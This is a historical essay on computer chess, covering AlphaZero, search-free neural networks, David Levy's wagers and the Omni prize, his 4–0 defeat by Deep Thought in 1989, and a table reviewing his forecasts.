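Chess programs later returned to selective search successfully by using neural networks, which learn from examples how to judge a position. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Silver and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that it examined about 60,000 positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish. Its network estimates which moves are promising,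 and the program spends most of its search time on those. Slate and Atkin's early program had tried to do the same with a much less accurate way of judging moves.

Ruoss and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, went further in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). Their network scores each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without working through any replies. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess. Lichess ratings run higher than official ones, and fast games favour a machine, so the rating does not prove that the network could beat a world champion at tournament speed.

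The saving also depends on what one counts. At three minutes a move, Deep Blue examined about 36 billion positions, while the network scores about 40 moves. But the network has 270 million adjustable numbers, and scoring each move takes tens of billions of arithmetic operations, or more than a trillion for a full decision. If Deep Blue needed a few thousand operations per position, the network uses roughly a hundredth as many operations. The network also learned from 10 million games whose positions Stockfish had searched and scored, and none of that computing would have counted toward McCarthy's limit of one second a move.

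## Levy's later bets, the Omni prize and his defeat in 1989

Levy bet on himself again within months of collecting his winnings, probably early in 1979. He told the Computer History Museum that Dan McCracken, the author of well-known textbooks on FORTRAN programming, had assumed he would no longer make such a bet. Levy thought no program would beat him for another five years, and they bet $1,000 on it. According to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, Levy would not bet on ten years again because he had seen how fast programs were improving.

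### Cray Blitz and the Omni prize

Levy won the second bet in April 1984 by beating Cray Blitz, the world computer chess champion, in a four-game match at Brunel University in west London. The program ran on a Cray X-MP supercomputer in Minnesota. Robert Hyatt, Albert Gower and Harry Nelson, a Livermore programmer, had developed it. Levy had retired from competitive chess in 1978, so he trained with Danny Kopec, another International Master. They refined the do-nothing strategy and played many fast games to improve his tactics.

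Levy won 4–0, but the Chessprogramming wiki's *Advances in Computer Chess 4* and LLNL both report that Cray Blitz lost the second and third games because of hardware failures. Levy thought in 2005 that one game might have been a forfeit. The program also lost about a minute on every move, because Gower sat at the board and sent Levy's moves to Hyatt in another room, who telephoned them to Nelson. Hyatt doubted that his team could have won even without these problems. But the other two games are weak evidence of how far ahead Levy was. If he had a 60% chance of winning each game, he would win both 36% of the time.

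Levy did not want a third bet, because he could see that Belle and other programs were catching up. He also thought it would be unfair to remove the target that programmers had aimed at for years. He therefore proposed a prize to *Omni* magazine. The first team whose program beat him in a match would receive $5,000, of which he would put up $1,000 and the magazine $4,000. The offer would stand for his lifetime. Levy remembered making it after the Cray Blitz match, but he may have made it several years earlier, since he connected it with Christopher Evans, a consulting editor at *Omni* who died in 1979. Unlike the bets, the prize could only cost Levy money, so his offer does not show that he expected to stay unbeaten.

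### The match with Deep Thought

The first serious challenger for the prize was Deep Thought. Four graduate students at Carnegie-Mellon University built it around a chip that one of them, Feng-hsiung Hsu, had designed. In November 1988 it beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, and tied for first place in a major tournament in California. It won the computer world championship the following May.

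Michie, who had lost £500 to Levy in 1978, arranged the match. He thought the do-nothing strategy might still work. In March 1989 Keene quoted him on an informal game between Deep Thought and Dominic Lawson, a journalist whose strength Michie put at about 2250. Levy had coached Lawson for about an hour. Lawson's waiting play got the program into serious trouble before he ran short of time and lost. Lawson later wrote in Standpoint that Larsen had taken the wrong approach by trying to beat the machine at tactics.

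Levy played Deep Thought on 12 and 13 December 1989 at the offices of the British Computer Society in London. Kopec had again helped him prepare. The machine stayed in Pittsburgh, and Peter Jansen relayed its moves by telephone. *ComputerChess History* (Marsland and Schaeffer, 1990) calls Jansen a player of modest standards. According to Jansen, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989*, bookmakers' odds before the match strongly favoured Levy, but Levy recalled predicting that he would lose 4–0. He lost by that score, and Deep Thought's team won the *Omni* prize.

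In the second game Levy, playing Black, got the kind of closed position he wanted, with the central pawns locked and only the c-file open. But by move 21 the program had both rooks on that file, and it used the file much as Levy had used the b-file against Chess 4.7 in Toronto. Material was even after 39 moves. Then the program's knight took a pawn beside Levy's king and, together with an advanced pawn, left the king with no square to move to. Levy resigned on move 42.

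Levy waited behind his pawns again in the fourth game. In 1978 he had relied on the program to weaken its own position by pushing pawns, but this time the program's pawn advances trapped one of his knights, and it took the knight on move 24.

Levy played sharply with White. By move 17 of the first game, both central files were open and he was a pawn down with an exposed king. In the third, he gave up a bishop for two pawns to drive the program's king into the open, and he lost in 22 moves. The Chessprogramming wiki attributes the defeat partly to Levy being out of practice and blundering.

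### Why waiting no longer worked

The do-nothing strategy depended on the program's short horizon and its poor judgement of quiet positions. Deep Thought searched further ahead and judged such positions better. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) gives its speed as 750,000 positions a second, about 208 times that of Chess 4.7. Each extra ply takes about six times as much work, so the added speed allowed a search about three plies deeper. Deep Thought also searched further along lines in which one side had only one good reply, and so found long forced sequences that a fixed-depth search would miss.

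Hsu and colleagues estimated that each extra ply added about 200 rating points. Three plies would therefore raise Chess 4.7's rating of 2030 to about 2630. Deep Thought's results after August 1988 corresponded to a rating above 2600, so its speed alone could account for most of the difference between the two programs. But three more plies would not have exposed the slow-acting weaknesses that Levy had exploited in Toronto, because a program needed a better scoring formula to detect them.

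Deep Thought had special circuits to score pawn structure, unopposed pawns and the placing of rooks on files. Its formula had about 120 adjustable parameters. The team set most of the weights automatically by looking for values that made the program prefer the moves masters had chosen in 900 sample games. Jansen told Levy that the team had added 30 new terms to the formula before their match.

The program still misjudged some positions. In October 1989 Kasparov easily won both games of a short match against an experimental version. Levy attributed the result to Kasparov steering into positions the program handled poorly, which is essentially what Levy had done in Toronto. By 1989, however, the program "could just see too much", as Levy told the Computer History Museum, and a person had to be much stronger than Levy to survive its tactics long enough for this approach to work.

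Deep Thought would probably have beaten Levy even in his best years. By the summer of 1990 it had scored 86% in 14 tournament games against International Masters. At that rate, an International Master could expect about half a point in four games.

### When did programs reach Levy's level?

The 1989 match gives only the latest possible date for when a program became good enough to beat Levy. No leading program had played him in a match since 1984, so one could have reached that level earlier without anyone noticing. Using 1989 therefore tends to overstate McCarthy's error. Levy's long retirement from competition has the opposite effect, because it made him easier to beat. It is better to compare the programs with his strength during the years of the original bet.

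OlimpBase's *Levy, David Neil Lawrence* gives his international rating as 2350 in 1972 and 2320 in 1974, 1976 and 1978, about 40 to 50 points below what he remembered for 1978. He thought American ratings ran about 150 points higher, which would make 2320 equivalent to 2470. The programs' ratings were mostly American:

| Date | Program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Chess 4.0 and Kaissa | just above 1600 |
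| August 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 1850 to 2030 |
| September 1983 | Belle | 2203 |
| July 1988 | HiTech | 2405 |
| After August 1988 | Deep Thought | above 2600, from its results in that period |
| Summer 1990 | Deep Thought | 2552, from all its rated games |

The figures for 1974 and Belle, and the lower figure for Chess 4.7, come from Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*. HiTech, a program by Berliner's group at Carnegie-Mellon, used a separate chip for each of the 64 squares. Its July 1988 rating comes from *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*.

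If the two rating scales were the same, programs needed a rating of 2320 to match Levy. A straight line from Belle's rating to HiTech's rises about 42 points a year and reaches 2320 in mid-1986. If Levy was right about the 150-point difference, programs needed 2470, which HiTech had not reached by July 1988 but Deep Thought passed later that year. Programs therefore reached Levy's level between 1986 and 1988, eight to ten years after the deadline. The later date is more likely, because the two scales differed and Levy had more practice than other masters at beating programs.

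HiTech's results against people fit this range. In 1987 it beat an International Master rated 2355 by 1½–½, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, though two games prove little. In September 1988 it beat the grandmaster Arnold Denker 3½–½, according to Berliner's *Hitech Defeats Denker in AGS Challenge Match*. Denker was 74 and well past his peak, but his rating at the time, 2410, was close to Levy's.

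Computers took longer to beat the world champion, which McCarthy had not bet they would do. IBM's Deep Blue, the successor to Deep Thought, defeated Kasparov in 1997, as the Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts.

### Levy's own forecasts

Levy went on making forecasts for almost thirty years after the original bet, and his record was mixed:

| Made in | Levy's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
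| 1968 | No program would beat him by August 1978 | Correct |
| 1973 | He would also win if the bet ran until 1988 | Correct, but programs were about as strong as he was by then |
| 1973 | No program would become an International Master before 2000 | Programs reached that strength by 1988 |
| 1974 | CHAOS's programmers could not master a rook ending within a year | Correct; he won $100 |
| 1977 | Kaissa's programmers could not master it either | Wrong; he lost a case of Scotch |
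| 1978–79 | A machine would one day be world champion | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1979 | He would stay unbeaten for five more years | Correct |
| 1984 | A program would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game by 1994 | Deep Thought did so in 1988 |
| 1989 | A program would beat the world champion in 2014 | Deep Blue did so in 1997 |
| 1989 | He would lose 4–0 to Deep Thought | Correct |
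| 1996 | Kasparov could beat Deep Blue 6–0 | Kasparov won 4–2 |

Levy's 1973 forecast about the International Master title was plainly about playing strength, and it was wrong by about twelve years. It is still technically correct only because the World Chess Federation does not give titles to computers. He also wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, but the match in Toronto changed his mind five years later. He then expected a machine to become champion but gave no date, which makes this forecast much easier to get right than his bets.

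Levy's two bets on the rook ending were that programmers could not make a computer play king, rook and pawn against king and rook perfectly for both sides. The CHAOS team found the task so hard that they had not started a year later. Levy made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov of the Kaissa team, with Scotch against vodka as the stakes, and lost in about a year. The Chess Programming Wiki reprints Levy's descriptions of both bets.

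Ken Thompson, who later built Belle, had told Levy in the mid-1970s how a computer could do it. The ending has only five pieces, so it has at most about 1.6 billion positions, counting which side is to move. A computer can start from the positions where the result is known and work backwards until it has labelled the rest. After that it only has to look up each move. Levy objected that the ending took too many plies, but a program that looks up its moves does not search ahead, so the number of plies makes no difference. Thompson was annoyed enough to spend about ten years on endings. As in 1968, Levy had assumed that a program would have to solve the problem in roughly the way that programs or people already played.

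Levy's best long-range forecast may have come from a graph. In 1986 he plotted programs' performance ratings against time and extended a straight line to the level of the world champion. In 2005 he recalled that the line had pointed to 1997, the correct year. But Phelps and Whitley (1993), in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, an online discussion of a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn, give the year as 1994, which would still be only three years early. The 1993 account is probably right, because a line through Levy's published ratings for 1974 and 1983 rises about 66 points a year and would reach 2930 in late 1994. That is Fischer's rating when he retired, 2780, plus Levy's 150-point adjustment for the American scale.

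Levy did not stick to it. At the computer world championship in May 1989, 43 programmers and strong players answered a survey about when a program would beat the world champion. The mean answer, excluding those who said never, was 2005. Hsu said 1994 and Levy said 2014. Kasparov lost in 1997, so Levy was off by 17 years, a much larger error than his own graph's. He had also expected Kasparov to win the 1997 match. He told the museum that he had been "conditioned" by years of hearing people predict faster progress than occurred.
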